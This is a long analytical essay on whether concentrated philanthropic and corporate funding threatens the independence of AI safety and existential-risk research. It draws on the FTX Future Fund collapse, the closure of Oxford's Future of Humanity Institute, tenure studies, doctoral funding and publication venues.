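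Researchers may not know what work the fund would refuse to support. The company that runs the fund's grant process says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, which is clear enough. But it also doesn't want to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI, and a researcher with a scathing report on an AI company has to guess whether the report would do that.

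An applicant also can't be sure whose opinion matters. In 2026 the company asked nine outside organisations for their views on 30 to 35 contested grants. It has named only four of them, including FAR.AI, which has itself received money from the fund. The panel's advice isn't binding, but an applicant might reasonably hesitate to criticise any organisation that could be on the panel.

None of this proves that anyone has held back a finding, a possibility Beard and Torres raised about existential-risk scholars. Testimony from researchers would be better evidence than inferences from a funder's rules.

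### Pressure on results

The crudest way for a funder to influence findings is to ask a researcher to change, delay or bury a result it dislikes. *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who had published trials of programmes to improve health behaviour, such as smoking, diet and exercise. The survey went to researchers from 208 trials published over about a decade and received 104 responses. It asked whether the funder had tried any of seven kinds of interference on that trial.

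Of the 98 authors who answered, 18 per cent reported at least one. The most common was a funder's reluctance to see "unfavourable" results published, which 9 per cent reported. Depending on what happened to the authors who didn't respond, the true figure for the 208 trials could be from 9 to 59 per cent. It could be higher for trials in general, because a survey of published trials misses any that a funder suppressed completely.

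In *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers*, by contrast, 95 per cent of respondents reported no pressure from funders or other outside parties to change a study's design, methods or results. The two surveys don't strictly conflict, because they asked different people different questions. McCrabb and colleagues asked only about trials of practical programmes, in which funders often have a direct interest.

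Surprisingly, their breakdown by type of funder shows that no author with industry or philanthropic funding reported interference. The highest rate, 28 per cent, was among authors funded by government bodies that do more than fund research, such as health departments and local councils. For dedicated research agencies it was 19 per cent. The results show that funders with nothing to sell sometimes interfere, and a health department, for example, may badly want its own programme to work. The groups were small and the differences weren't statistically reliable, so we can't conclude that philanthropists behave better.

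### Philanthropists compared with companies

A company that tests its own product earns more if the test goes well, whatever the truth, so it is easy to predict which way its research is likely to lean. This is harder to predict for research funded by a philanthropist. If she pays for research on a danger that turns out to be imaginary, she has wasted her money, so she has a reason to want to know. But she may also have spent years warning people about the danger, and it would be embarrassing to take that back.

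Some philanthropists have paid for research with results they can't have hoped for. The John Templeton Foundation provided $2.4 million for a trial of whether strangers' prayers help heart patients. According to Harvard Gazette's *Prayers don't help heart surgery patients* (2006), researchers divided 1,802 people having bypass surgery into three groups. Nobody in the study prayed for the first group. The second received prayers without knowing whether they would, and the third knew that people were praying for them. Prayer didn't reduce complications, which affected 59 per cent of the patients who knew about the prayers and 51 per cent of those who received none. The results appeared in the *American Heart Journal*.

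A randomised trial with a fixed list of outcomes leaves a funder little room to dispute the results. Much existential-risk research has no equivalent safeguard, because its conclusions depend on judgement.

A second case ended less well for the researchers. WIRED's *The Struggles of a $40 Million Nutrition Science Crusade* describes the Nutrition Science Initiative (NuSI), a nonprofit whose founders suspected that carbohydrates cause obesity by raising insulin. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation gave NuSI $4.7 million and committed another $35.5 million. NuSI recruited scientists who doubted the theory, including Kevin Hall of the US National Institutes of Health. The contract gave NuSI no control over the first study's published conclusions.

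Hall and his colleagues kept 17 overweight men in research wards for two months and found that a very low-carbohydrate diet made relatively little difference to how much energy they burned. NuSI responded with long criticisms of the study. The scientists wrote to NuSI asking it to restore their academic freedom, but its co-founder Gary Taubes insisted that their freedom had never been in danger. Hall left in early 2016. The study came out that July, and the nutritionist Marion Nestle quotes its statement that the investigators had "retained full editorial control". Hall said publicly that this study and an earlier one of his "basically falsify" the theory.

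By the end of the summer, the Arnold Foundation had decided not to pay for the larger second phase. It later gave David Ludwig, who had co-led a different NuSI study, $12 million to continue the research independently.

So the contract protected the finding but not the scientists' next grant. It is hard to tell whether they lost it because of the result. Taubes had real objections to the method, including that the men had begun losing weight before they changed diet, and the foundation declined to explain how its relationship with NuSI ended. The foundation also kept funding research into the same question. A donor who dislikes a result may act the same way as one who thinks the study was flawed, and donors may not always know which motive is theirs.

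In AI safety, the claim that the donor sells no product is only partly true. Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, but Manifund reports that by default neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures keeps the shares. They go to a charity that pays for mosquito nets, as the Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This is meant to prevent Coefficient from having a financial interest in companies affected by the AI policy work it funds. The Astralis Foundation, another funder on Manifund's list, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

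The OpenAI Foundation is much closer to a commercial sponsor, because its stake in OpenAI is worth more when the company does well. Anthropic's co-founders will be in a similar position for as long as they hold their shares. These donors gain if the public believes that AI is profitable and under control, while donors who have warned of catastrophe for a decade may feel vindicated if AI isn't under control. Some donors have a financial stake in AI and have also warned of catastrophe, so it is much harder to predict which way their money will push the research than it would be for a drug company.

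## What happened when a funder or host university withdrew

Researchers can more easily ignore a donor's wishes if they could carry on without the donor's money. A funder's share of their income is only a rough guide to whether they could. Suppose two research groups each get 70 per cent of their income from the same foundation, and it closes. One group finds a new backer within a month, while the other lays off its staff. Their funding shares didn't show this difference in how much they depended on the foundation, which became clear only after it closed.

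A withdrawal is a more direct test of independence because it shows whether anyone replaces the lost support, who does, and how quickly. The test is imperfect because donors tend to run short of money at the same time, and groups that survived are easier to find than groups that vanished.

### The collapse of FTX

In February 2022 the charitable foundation attached to FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought it could manage up to $1 billion. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $20 million of this was for work on AI and $30 million for work on biological threats and recovery from catastrophes.

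The Future Fund gave both fields a second very large donor and let many people choose grants. This seemed good for the fields' independence, but all of the money depended on one man's business. The fund gave more than 100 "regrantors" their own budgets, which ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars but were mostly towards the lower end, and it typically reviewed their choices within 72 hours. By June, regrantors had made 168 of the fund's 262 grants, worth $31 million in total. The fund's own staff had picked only 25 grants, but these were worth $73 million.

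FTX collapsed that November. The fund's team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. Recipients included universities and established nonprofits. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* lists $1.5 million for Cornell University and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit.

Individuals were probably more exposed. Nearly half of the grants made by June were for less than $50,000, and many paid for a student's summer research or a career change. One law graduate had chosen biosecurity research over a pending offer from a law firm after the fund approved his grant within a day. Anyone who had made a similar choice but hadn't yet received the money could lose their income with no employer to fall back on.

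Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the obvious funder to step in, but it was short of money too. Its available assets fell by about half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. It responded to the collapse by pausing most new commitments in its longtermist programmes, which included AI safety and biosecurity. The pause was meant to last about a month. Karnofsky (2023), then one of its two chief executives, announced its end on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

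In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost funding from the Future Fund. Staff would judge these by the same standard as other applications, though they would give some weight to stability and continuity. They were also about to raise that standard, and warned that a sizeable fraction of applicants might get nothing.

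Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining donor, slowly replaced part of the lost money. It recommended $350,000 over three years for research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalise to cases they weren't trained on, and a total of $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions. Its review of 2023 describes a "sizable funding gap" and support for only some of the affected organisations. Its grants for work on catastrophic risks had not increased much by the end of that year, although it was hiring people to make more of them.

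The collapse must have made funding more concentrated, but the rescue itself may have added little, so refusing to help would have been a poor way to protect the fields' independence. Suppose one donor gives $60 million a year, a second gives $25 million and everyone else gives $15 million. If the second donor disappears, the first donor's share rises from 60 to 80 per cent without it giving any more. If it then replaces $10 million of the lost money, its share rises only to 82 per cent.

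The rescue probably did more to concentrate decisions, because projects that had needed to convince only one of 100 regrantors now had to meet a single organisation's standard. Open Philanthropy offset this a little by sharing applications with other donors. Bastian Stern, who worked there, said that donors with at least six figures to give could either contribute to its rescue effort or ask it to forward particular kinds of applications, with the applicants' permission.

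### Money that had to go back

Grantees who had already received their money could also lose it, because FTX's bankruptcy estate tried to recover donations for the company's creditors. Its lawyers pursued the largest gifts first and concluded that the smallest weren't worth the cost of recovering. According to the *FTX Examiner Report*, the estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court.

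Some recipients could repay easily. Stanford University agreed to return all its gifts from FTX and related entities (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return 'entirety' of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*). BERI, a nonprofit that supports university researchers working on existential risk, also returned all its FTX funds. The FTX estate looked into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, according to Nover's *Hard Numbers*.

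FTX's collapse was harder on groups that had already spent its money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had received around $4 million and spent almost all of it by then. It later tried to raise money to repay FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined to fund the repayment. A group in this position has to replace its future income and also find money for work it has already done. New donors may not want their grants to go to a failed exchange's customers.

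The recovery effort also showed that when projects share a host charity, a claim against the host can threaten even those that never took money from FTX. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, hosted several effective altruism projects, including the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. The two charities paid the estate $26.8 million to settle its claims. Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* that it would turn its projects into separate organisations.

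### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute had already replaced one main funder with another. From 2005 to 2016 it got about 60 per cent of its funding from the Oxford school that James Martin had endowed. Open Philanthropy then became its most important funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged. Yet Sandberg writes that much of it remained unspent, because the faculty had limited capacity to process new hires and later stopped the institute from hiring.

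The institute had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Ough reports that negotiation occasionally eased the hiring freeze, but by June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

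Philanthropic funding did not free the institute from the university's restrictions. Early in the pandemic, the institute's researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19, and a donor offered to pay for a global version. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened. The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to tell Oxford's vice-chancellor that the institute needed more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university took this badly.

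Former staff blame the faculty. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and every former staff member Ough interviewed thought the freezes were meant to stifle the institute's work. The university told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for research and decided to close the institute after doing so. Nick Bostrom, the director, said the university had told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

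Some insider accounts support the university. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to help run the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Senior researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021, writing in his letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with Oxford. Sandberg concedes that the institute invested too little in university politics. In January 2023 the university suspended Bostrom over a racist email he had written in 1996. It cleared him in August 2023, and Bostrom says the university told him the email had nothing to do with the closure.

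Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The gap widened as donors began to give with fewer conditions and researchers could spend less effort on work that other academics would recognise. The institute gained freedom from ordinary academic funders but became more vulnerable to its host, because other academics still decided whom it could hire. Hiring senior people from disciplines that belonged to other faculties was nearly impossible.

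When Ough wrote in November 2024, the Global Priorities Institute was still operating in the same faculty. Its work was similarly broad but more conventionally academic, so Oxford doesn't seem to have objected to the subject itself.

### Why an endowment would not have been enough

A larger endowment would have protected the Future of Humanity Institute against losing Open Philanthropy's funding, but the institute would still have needed the faculty's approval to hire anyone. To survive a dispute with its host university, a research group needs another organization that can employ its staff and receive its grants, and it has to move before too many people leave.

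The institute's AI governance team, which had become its largest, left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent organisation. Senior staff also discussed moving the rest of the institute to one of Oxford's colleges or the physics faculty, or making it independent, but they valued the connection with Oxford and none of the plans worked out.

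Most of the well-known researchers found other places to work. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, Anders Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded an AI safety start-up. The field therefore kept many of its people and topics, which is some evidence of resilience. But it lost two things that are harder to replace through individual jobs elsewhere: a place where philosophers, biologists and computer scientists worked on the same questions, and a programme that gave young researchers two years to find a topic.

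The largest donor didn't mount a rescue here, so the closure didn't increase funding concentration the way FTX's collapse did. But leaving a university can make a group more dependent on donors, since an independent organisation has to fund its own premises and administration. If the donor who already pays for its research also covers those costs, the group depends less on the university but more on that donor.

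### The topics that Good Ventures dropped

Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller causes in 2024, although it still had plenty of money and planned to give more overall. It said the exits affected less than 10 per cent of any one focus area and that it was keeping all its main programmes. It also hoped other donors would step in and diversify those causes' funding.

Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, a subject often called digital minds, but Good Ventures decided not to fund it. The decision showed the limits of the staff's authority. Open Philanthropy had already said in its review of 2023 that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz were becoming more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views.

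Good Ventures' announcement didn't list the causes it was leaving. The best-known losses were in animal welfare, including work on wild animals and on farmed shrimp and insects. That work is outside existential-risk studies and AI safety. Research on digital minds, which also lost funding, is closer to those fields, and the Future of Humanity Institute had run a programme on it. The evidence on whether other donors replaced the lost funding therefore comes mostly from neighbouring fields with some of the same donors.

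Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, described its losses in the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Grants for work on invertebrates and wild animals had supported much of its research over the previous 18 months. Another philanthropic funder, the Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain the organisation's insect welfare work through 2026, but its other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities had raised some money for research on digital minds but had no long-term commitments.

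The Navigation Fund also supported other groups that had lost funding. It didn't publish a list of these groups, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap it filled. One commenter on *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* understood that at least one charity had seen being named as a risk to its reputation.

A cut of less than 5 per cent in one donor's giving could remove much of the support for a small area of research while barely changing the figures for the whole field. Those figures could even make a cut look like an improvement. Suppose a donor provides $80 million of a field's $100 million, then cuts its giving by $20 million, and nobody replaces the money. The donor's share falls from 80 to 75 per cent, so the field looks less dependent on it, but only because the field has lost a fifth of its income.

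By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to fund work on digital minds again. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and some research on the long-run future. Its return doesn't show that researchers on those topics could manage without its money. A group that had found new backers in the meantime would be much less dependent on Good Ventures than one that had waited for it to return.

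## Permanent posts and doctoral training

Oxford could close the Future of Humanity Institute without dismissing the remaining researchers by letting their contracts run out. Closing it would have been harder if they had held permanent posts, which continue after a grant ends. Such posts also protect researchers who disagree with a donor. Whoever selects and pays doctoral students influences who will later be qualified for these posts.

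### What a permanent post protects

The best-known kind of permanent post is tenure. American universities introduced it in the early twentieth century, partly to protect academics with unpopular views from arbitrary dismissal. A tenured professor can still lose her job for serious misconduct, or if the university is in deep financial trouble or closes her programme.

The exception for closed programmes matters for existential-risk studies because the field developed in interdisciplinary centres. If a university closes a centre, a philosopher with tenure in the philosophy department should keep her salary, but a colleague whose post belongs to the centre may lose his. Anyone counting permanent posts therefore has to check which part of the university is obliged to fund each one.

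Many jobs at nonprofits and companies also have no end date, but these employers can usually dismiss staff when money runs short or priorities change. A nonprofit with one main donor can't offer its staff much more security than the donor offers it. Counting such jobs together with tenured ones would therefore be misleading.

In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American academics who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, from five years before tenure to five years after. On average, their publication rate rose until the year before tenure. Afterwards, it stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry but fell in mathematics, economics and a few other subjects.

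Nearly all of these academics kept at least one of their old topics, and about two-thirds took up at least one new topic within five years. Their papers also became more likely to draw on unusual combinations of earlier work, but a smaller share ranked among the most cited 5 per cent for their subfield and year.

This is roughly what one would expect if job security let people take more risks, but it doesn't prove that tenure was the cause. People with similar doctorates who went to Europe or to American government laboratories showed no comparable break in how much they published, so that break seems tied to tenure. The shift towards unusual work was more gradual, with no obvious jump in the tenure year, and may have happened because researchers move on as their old topics yield less. The sample also leaves out the humanities, so it can't show how tenure affects philosophers, who have done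 a lot of the work in existential-risk studies. Taking up a new topic is also much less risky than publishing a conclusion that a funder dislikes.

### What it leaves exposed

A tenured researcher may still need grants, and how much she needs them depends on her subject. Tripodi and colleagues describe laboratory disciplines as reliant on grants and on teams of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Much technical AI safety research works like this, whereas a philosopher working alone can write a paper on existential risk. A permanent post therefore probably gives more independence to the philosopher than to the head of an AI laboratory. Two fields with the same share of permanent posts could therefore differ in how independent their researchers are.

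Suppose a tenured computer scientist finds that a technique favoured by the largest AI safety donor doesn't work. She can publish the result without risking her salary, but her doctoral students will soon apply for jobs at organisations that the donor supports, and they may not want their names on the paper. If she cares about their careers, she may hesitate to publish it.

Promotion is another source of pressure. An associate professor who wants a full professorship has to impress senior colleagues and, usually, outside referees. In a large discipline, most of them will have no connection with her donor, and having to meet their standards can help her resist the donor's wishes, but in a small specialism the referees may hold grants from the same donor.

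### Who counts as a researcher

The share of researchers with permanent posts depends heavily on who is counted. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 20 have permanent university posts, 30 have fixed-term university posts and 50 work for nonprofits or companies. Then 20 per cent of all its researchers have permanent university posts, as do 40 per cent of its university researchers. The 40 per cent figure is the right one for comparing the field with other university subjects, but the 20 per cent figure is a better guide to how many of its researchers could quarrel with a donor without risking their jobs.

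Here is how several changes, each starting from those 100 researchers, would affect the two figures:

| Change | Permanent posts | Share of all researchers | Share of university researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20% | 40% |
| Nonprofits and companies hire 50 more people | 20 | 13% | 40% |
| Universities make 10 fixed-term posts permanent | 30 | 30% | 60% |
| Ten permanent staff leave for companies | 10 | 10% | 25% |
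| All 30 fixed-term posts lapse and nobody finds other work in the field | 20 | 29% | 100% |

When the fixed-term posts end, both shares rise, although nobody's job has become more secure and 30 people have left the field. A rising share is an improvement only if the number of permanent posts also rises.

Part-time involvement complicates the count further. If the 20 permanent staff each spend a quarter of their time on the field and everyone else works on it full time, the permanent staff make up five of 85 full-time equivalents, or about 6 per cent. But they may have more influence than their share of the work, because they are the ones who can supervise doctorates and sit on appointment committees.

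### What the available counts show

Neither AI safety nor existential-risk studies seems to have a published headcount that separates permanent from temporary posts. Temporary posts are common in universities generally. In the United States, adjuncts, who teach on limited-term contracts and aren't eligible for tenure, rose from about 24 per cent of teaching staff in 1975 to more than 40 per cent in 2011. If many people in either field were on short contracts, that would partly reflect how universities now employ people. However, the American figures don't cover grant-funded researchers who do no teaching.

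Counts of AI safety papers give some idea of how many researchers in the field could have permanent posts by now. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers from 2020 and 1,282 from 2025 at the conferences it covered, with growth accelerating sharply after 2023. The number of researchers may not have grown 38-fold, since one person can write several papers and most papers have several authors. Still, many authors must be fairly new to the subject.

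New researchers can't have tenure yet. In the records Tripodi and colleagues compared, academics got tenure between six and 14 years after their doctorates. Someone who began a five-year doctorate on AI safety in 2023 would finish in 2028 and, if tenure took six more years, get it in 2034. A low share of permanent posts in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that universities were refusing to make room for the field. Comparing AI safety with another branch of machine learning that had grown as quickly would be more informative.

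University researchers write much of the published work on AI safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared universities with companies from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Universities had the equivalent of 438 papers on safety and reliability, and companies had 255. Companies' share was 37 per cent, higher than their 29 per cent share of generative AI research as a whole. These figures provide little information about nonprofits such as Redwood Research, and a university paper may be the work of a doctoral student whose funding ends next year.

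Existential-risk studies is small enough that individual posts matter. In late 2026 the London School of Economics (LSE) advertised two jobs in a new group that will do philosophical research on the world's most pressing problems. According to LSE's *Research Officers for the Global Priorities Research Group (GPRG)*, each post is funded for four years, with a salary starting at £43,277. The ability to work on large-scale risks from advanced AI is desirable but not essential, so the group belongs only partly to existential-risk studies.

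These posts are temporary, but they come with a lot of freedom. The researchers must spend at least half their time on the group's agenda, which they will help to set. Near the end of the four years, though, they will have to find another employer. LSE wants people who can publish in top journals or with leading presses in philosophy, and other philosophy departments will probably want the same. That gives the researchers a reason to choose topics that interest philosophers outside the group.

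Researchers in a new field can also get their job security from older disciplines. Three people founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge: Huw Price, who held a chair in philosophy there; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal; and the donor Jaan Tallinn. Price and Rees had already made their reputations in other fields and didn't depend on the new one for their careers.

AI safety could do this on a larger scale. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to choose an open problem in a language they already know, reduce it to the simplest interesting case and start proving things. A tenured mathematician could do this work without donor funding. She wouldn't be listed on any AI safety organisation's staff page, so a count based on those pages would miss some of the field's most independent contributors.

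Other ways of expanding the field would do little to make it more independent. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) tests whether IT consulting firms could supply engineers and researchers for technical safety work. If funders took up the idea, the field could grow quickly. But consultants work on what their clients pay for, and the share of researchers with permanent posts would fall.

### Who controls a doctorate

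Even a field with no permanent posts of its own can gain some independence by having its students take doctorates at universities. A donor may pay for a doctorate, but the university decides whether to award it, and its examiners normally have no obligation to the donor. A student who finishes also has a qualification that employers outside the field recognise.

However, the supervisor has a lot of influence. In jobRxiv's *Funded PhDs in multi-agent AI safety, security, and privacy*, Guy Zyskind of the University of Miami advertises places in his own laboratory for students starting in 2027. Under this common arrangement, a student accepts a broad topic along with the place. If a donor chose the supervisor, it has indirectly affected what the student learns, even if it has never heard of the student.

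A donor can also pay for a particular student. In 2026 Mace AI agreed to fund a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, in a laboratory that works on AI safety and explaining how AI systems reach decisions. Greg Frank, the company's chief scientist, values university research partly because other people can inspect and verify the methods. Mace AI (2026) has committed only to the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. American doctorates usually take much longer, so the student may need several renewals or another source of money.

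The laboratory's head, Chirag Agarwal, is an assistant professor, a rank that American academics usually hold before tenure. The student's funding is temporary, and the supervisor's job may not be secure either. How much power this gives the company depends on whether the university would support the student if the company withdrew. If it would not, the student has good reason to keep the company happy.

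The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* is for students who work on how AI systems with different goals might cooperate. It doesn't pay for tuition or living costs. Each fellow gets $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants, and travel to the foundation's events. Fellows must be enrolled at an accredited university, and they can renew each year if their research stays on cooperative AI and the foundation has the money.

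The condition on topics is less worrying because the fellowship pays small sums. A fellow who became more interested in another subject would lose a useful budget, but she could still pay her rent and finish her thesis. If the fellowship covered everything, the same condition might force her to choose between the new subject and the doctorate. The drawback is that a student with no other funding can't use the fellowship to start a doctorate, so another funder or the university has to choose her first.

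The foundation's judges also look at how important the results would be, how tractable the problem is and whether someone else would soon do similar work. These are close to the tests effective altruists use to rank causes. Examiners usually ask whether a thesis makes an original contribution and whether its arguments are sound. A thesis could pass even if it concluded that the whole problem mattered less than the foundation thinks, so it helps that different people choose the fellows and examine their work.

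### Short programmes

Many people now enter AI safety without a doctorate. The MATS and SPAR programmes pair newcomers with mentors for a first research project. According to *How much technical talent is there?*, MATS has supported several hundred people since 2021. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the usual academic and company routes, reports that most of the programmes it lists require neither a doctorate nor machine learning publications.

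These programmes can bring in talented people whom a university would turn away or take years to train, and they let people change subject faster than a doctoral student usually could. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs fellowships that last a few months. Its fellows in early 2026 came from various professions and disciplines, and according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), some chose projects in fields entirely new to them.

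The mentors have more power than a doctoral supervisor in one respect, because no independent examiner judges the work. A newcomer's next employer may have little evidence besides the project and the mentor's opinion of it. This arrangement works well if the mentors disagree with one another and recommend newcomers who disagree with them. If the mentors mostly share a view, newcomers have a strong incentive to adopt it.

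Mentors also choose most of the research questions. Garg compares each project offered to a bet on what the next researchers should learn. He had been applying for short-term jobs in AI safety for a few months, mostly without success. One person's experience can't show how fair the selection is, but it is a reminder that counts of successful applicants leave out everyone the mentors rejected.

Programmes' own totals can be hard to interpret. Apart Research, a nonprofit that studies harmful manipulation by AI, runs weekend research events called Sprints. It reports more than 8,700 participants and 1,700 projects, and a little over 100 researchers in its longer fellowship. Most of the 8,700 have probably not become AI safety researchers, so a headcount that included them would be far too high. The number of fellows is a better measure of entry into the field, but it doesn't show how many stayed.

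Graduates' later jobs would be more informative than the number of entrants, provided the data showed who funded those jobs. Suppose 80 of a programme's 100 graduates work in AI safety three years later. The programme could fairly call that a success, but if 60 of them worked for organisations that relied on the programme's donor, the figure would also reflect how much that donor had come to control. The field would be stronger if fewer graduates had stayed but their employers had many different funders.

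### Where trained researchers go

Training more people doesn't necessarily put more of them in academic jobs. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that in 2010, 44.4 per cent of people with new AI doctorates went into industry and 42.1 per cent into academia. By 2019, the figures were 65.7 per cent and 23.7 per cent. At the 2019 rate, universities would have had to award about 78 per cent more AI doctorates than in 2010 to send the same number of people into academic jobs.

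Those figures cover AI in general and predate the boom in chatbots, so AI safety may look different now. They also don't record how many of the academic jobs were permanent. Still, they show why the number of doctoral students is a poor substitute for the number of researchers with secure jobs.

In 2019, 33 academics left AI posts at North American universities for industry, and 28 of them had tenure. The tenured academics could have stayed, so fear of dismissal is unlikely to explain why most of them left. Companies offered something they preferred, perhaps money, computing power or colleagues. Creating permanent posts may therefore help AI safety less than existential-risk studies, where no industry is trying to hire academics on that scale.

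AI companies now recruit experienced academics directly. In late 2026 Anthropic invited professors in quantitative subjects, company founders and senior engineers to apply for placements lasting six weeks to six months. The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or roughly $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. Participants work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. The company hopes that by the end they will be ready to work full time on AI research, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

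A short stay at a company can be a good way for a tenured professor to learn about advanced models without giving up her job, if her university lets her come back. In that case, the stay might even strengthen university research. If she moves permanently, she leaves a post that protects her from dismissal for unpopular views for one that probably doesn't, and her university may not replace her with another AI safety researcher.

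### Whether leaving the university frees researchers

Some researchers would welcome that exchange, because universities can restrict them too, as Oxford did the Future of Humanity Institute. Disciplines reward work that their journals will publish and their senior members can understand. Anyone who wants tenure has to produce such work for years before getting any protection. The finding that academics do more unusual work after tenure is consistent with the suspicion that many avoid risky work beforehand. A nonprofit can hire someone with an odd but promising idea straight away.

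A field could have hundreds of permanent university posts and still be timid if only conventional people got them, which is a serious objection to treating such posts as the main sign of intellectual independence. But leaving a university may not change a researcher's assumptions. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on experts in AI safety and ethics, argues that researchers at elite universities and major laboratories often prefer technical and quantitative methods. Work based on interviews or on the participation of affected people then gets less attention in both places. Someone who moves from a computer science department to an AI company may escape the department's committees but find that her new colleagues judge research in much the same way.

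The number of possible employers also matters. A philosopher rejected by one department can apply to dozens of others, and existential-risk donors fund few of them. An AI safety researcher outside the universities can also apply to many organisations, but a large share of the nonprofits depend on Coefficient Giving. Philosophy may be narrow-minded, but its funding comes from more separate sources. That advantage shrinks if every department judges candidates by the same few journals.

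A doctorate gives a researcher some protection because it makes it easier to move between nonprofits and universities. If she falls out with her nonprofit's donor, she can leave and compete for a university job. Someone who entered the field through a short programme may have done equally good research but would find that move much harder.

The method that Tripodi and colleagues used to study tenure could help test whether leaving a university gives researchers more freedom. They grouped each academic's papers into topics by their shared references. Someone could do the same for researchers who left universities for AI safety nonprofits or companies, from five years before the move to five years after, and compare them with similar researchers who stayed. If those who left took up a wider range of topics, the case for leaving would be much stronger. It would be weaker if their new topics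 mostly matched the priorities of their new employer's funders, although some would have moved because they already shared those priorities.

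## Journals, learned societies and peer review

A researcher who leaves a university for a nonprofit still needs someone to judge her work. If her colleagues do this through journals, conferences and prizes, a donor who wants to fund good research can rely on their judgement. Without a trusted process like this, people may treat a large grant as evidence that her work is good.

Honours matter for the same reason. Jacob Tsimerman, who now works on AI safety at OpenAI, won a Fields Medal in 2026 for his work in arithmetic geometry, according to the Alignment Journal, a new publication that he advises. That reputation comes from mathematicians and AI safety donors cannot take it away, whereas the winners of Open Philanthropy's essay contest on AI received their prizes from a funder.

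### Where the two fields publish

Existential-risk researchers mostly publish in journals in other fields. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found 3,437 documents in a large open database that contained the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They grouped these by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. After removing irrelevant material, they had 1,105 documents in ten clusters. The literature grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though some of these only mention the subject in passing.

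No journal covers the whole field. *Futures* and *AI & Society* publish much of the work, but *Futures* covers only the cluster of foundational texts, and *AI & Society* only the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk. This spread makes the research hard to find, but it also means the field's donors have little influence over the editors who judge it.

Open Philanthropy funded the study by Jehn and colleagues, and several of its authors work at organisations that produce much of the literature it counted. But the study appeared in a journal of the European Geosciences Union, after review by two anonymous referees.

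AI safety researchers rely more on machine-learning conferences, which publish full papers and carry more prestige in that discipline than most journals. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three of the twelve specialise in ethics, fairness or security, and together they published only about 1,600 papers in total. The other nine, which are general conferences on machine learning or language processing, therefore accepted at least 4,800 of the safety and ethics papers.

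Both fields also use places where nobody has to approve a paper's conclusions before it appears:

| Place of publication | Who runs it | Who judges the work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Futures* | Elsevier, a commercial publisher | Editors and referees | Mainly subscribers |
| Large machine-learning conferences | Mostly nonprofit bodies led by researchers | Reviewers, many of whom have submitted papers themselves | Participants and company sponsors |
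| arXiv, a store of preprints | A service long based at Cornell University | Moderators screen papers but don't referee them | Universities, foundations and other donors |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Lightcone Infrastructure | Readers, through votes and comments | Donors, including Jaan Tallinn |

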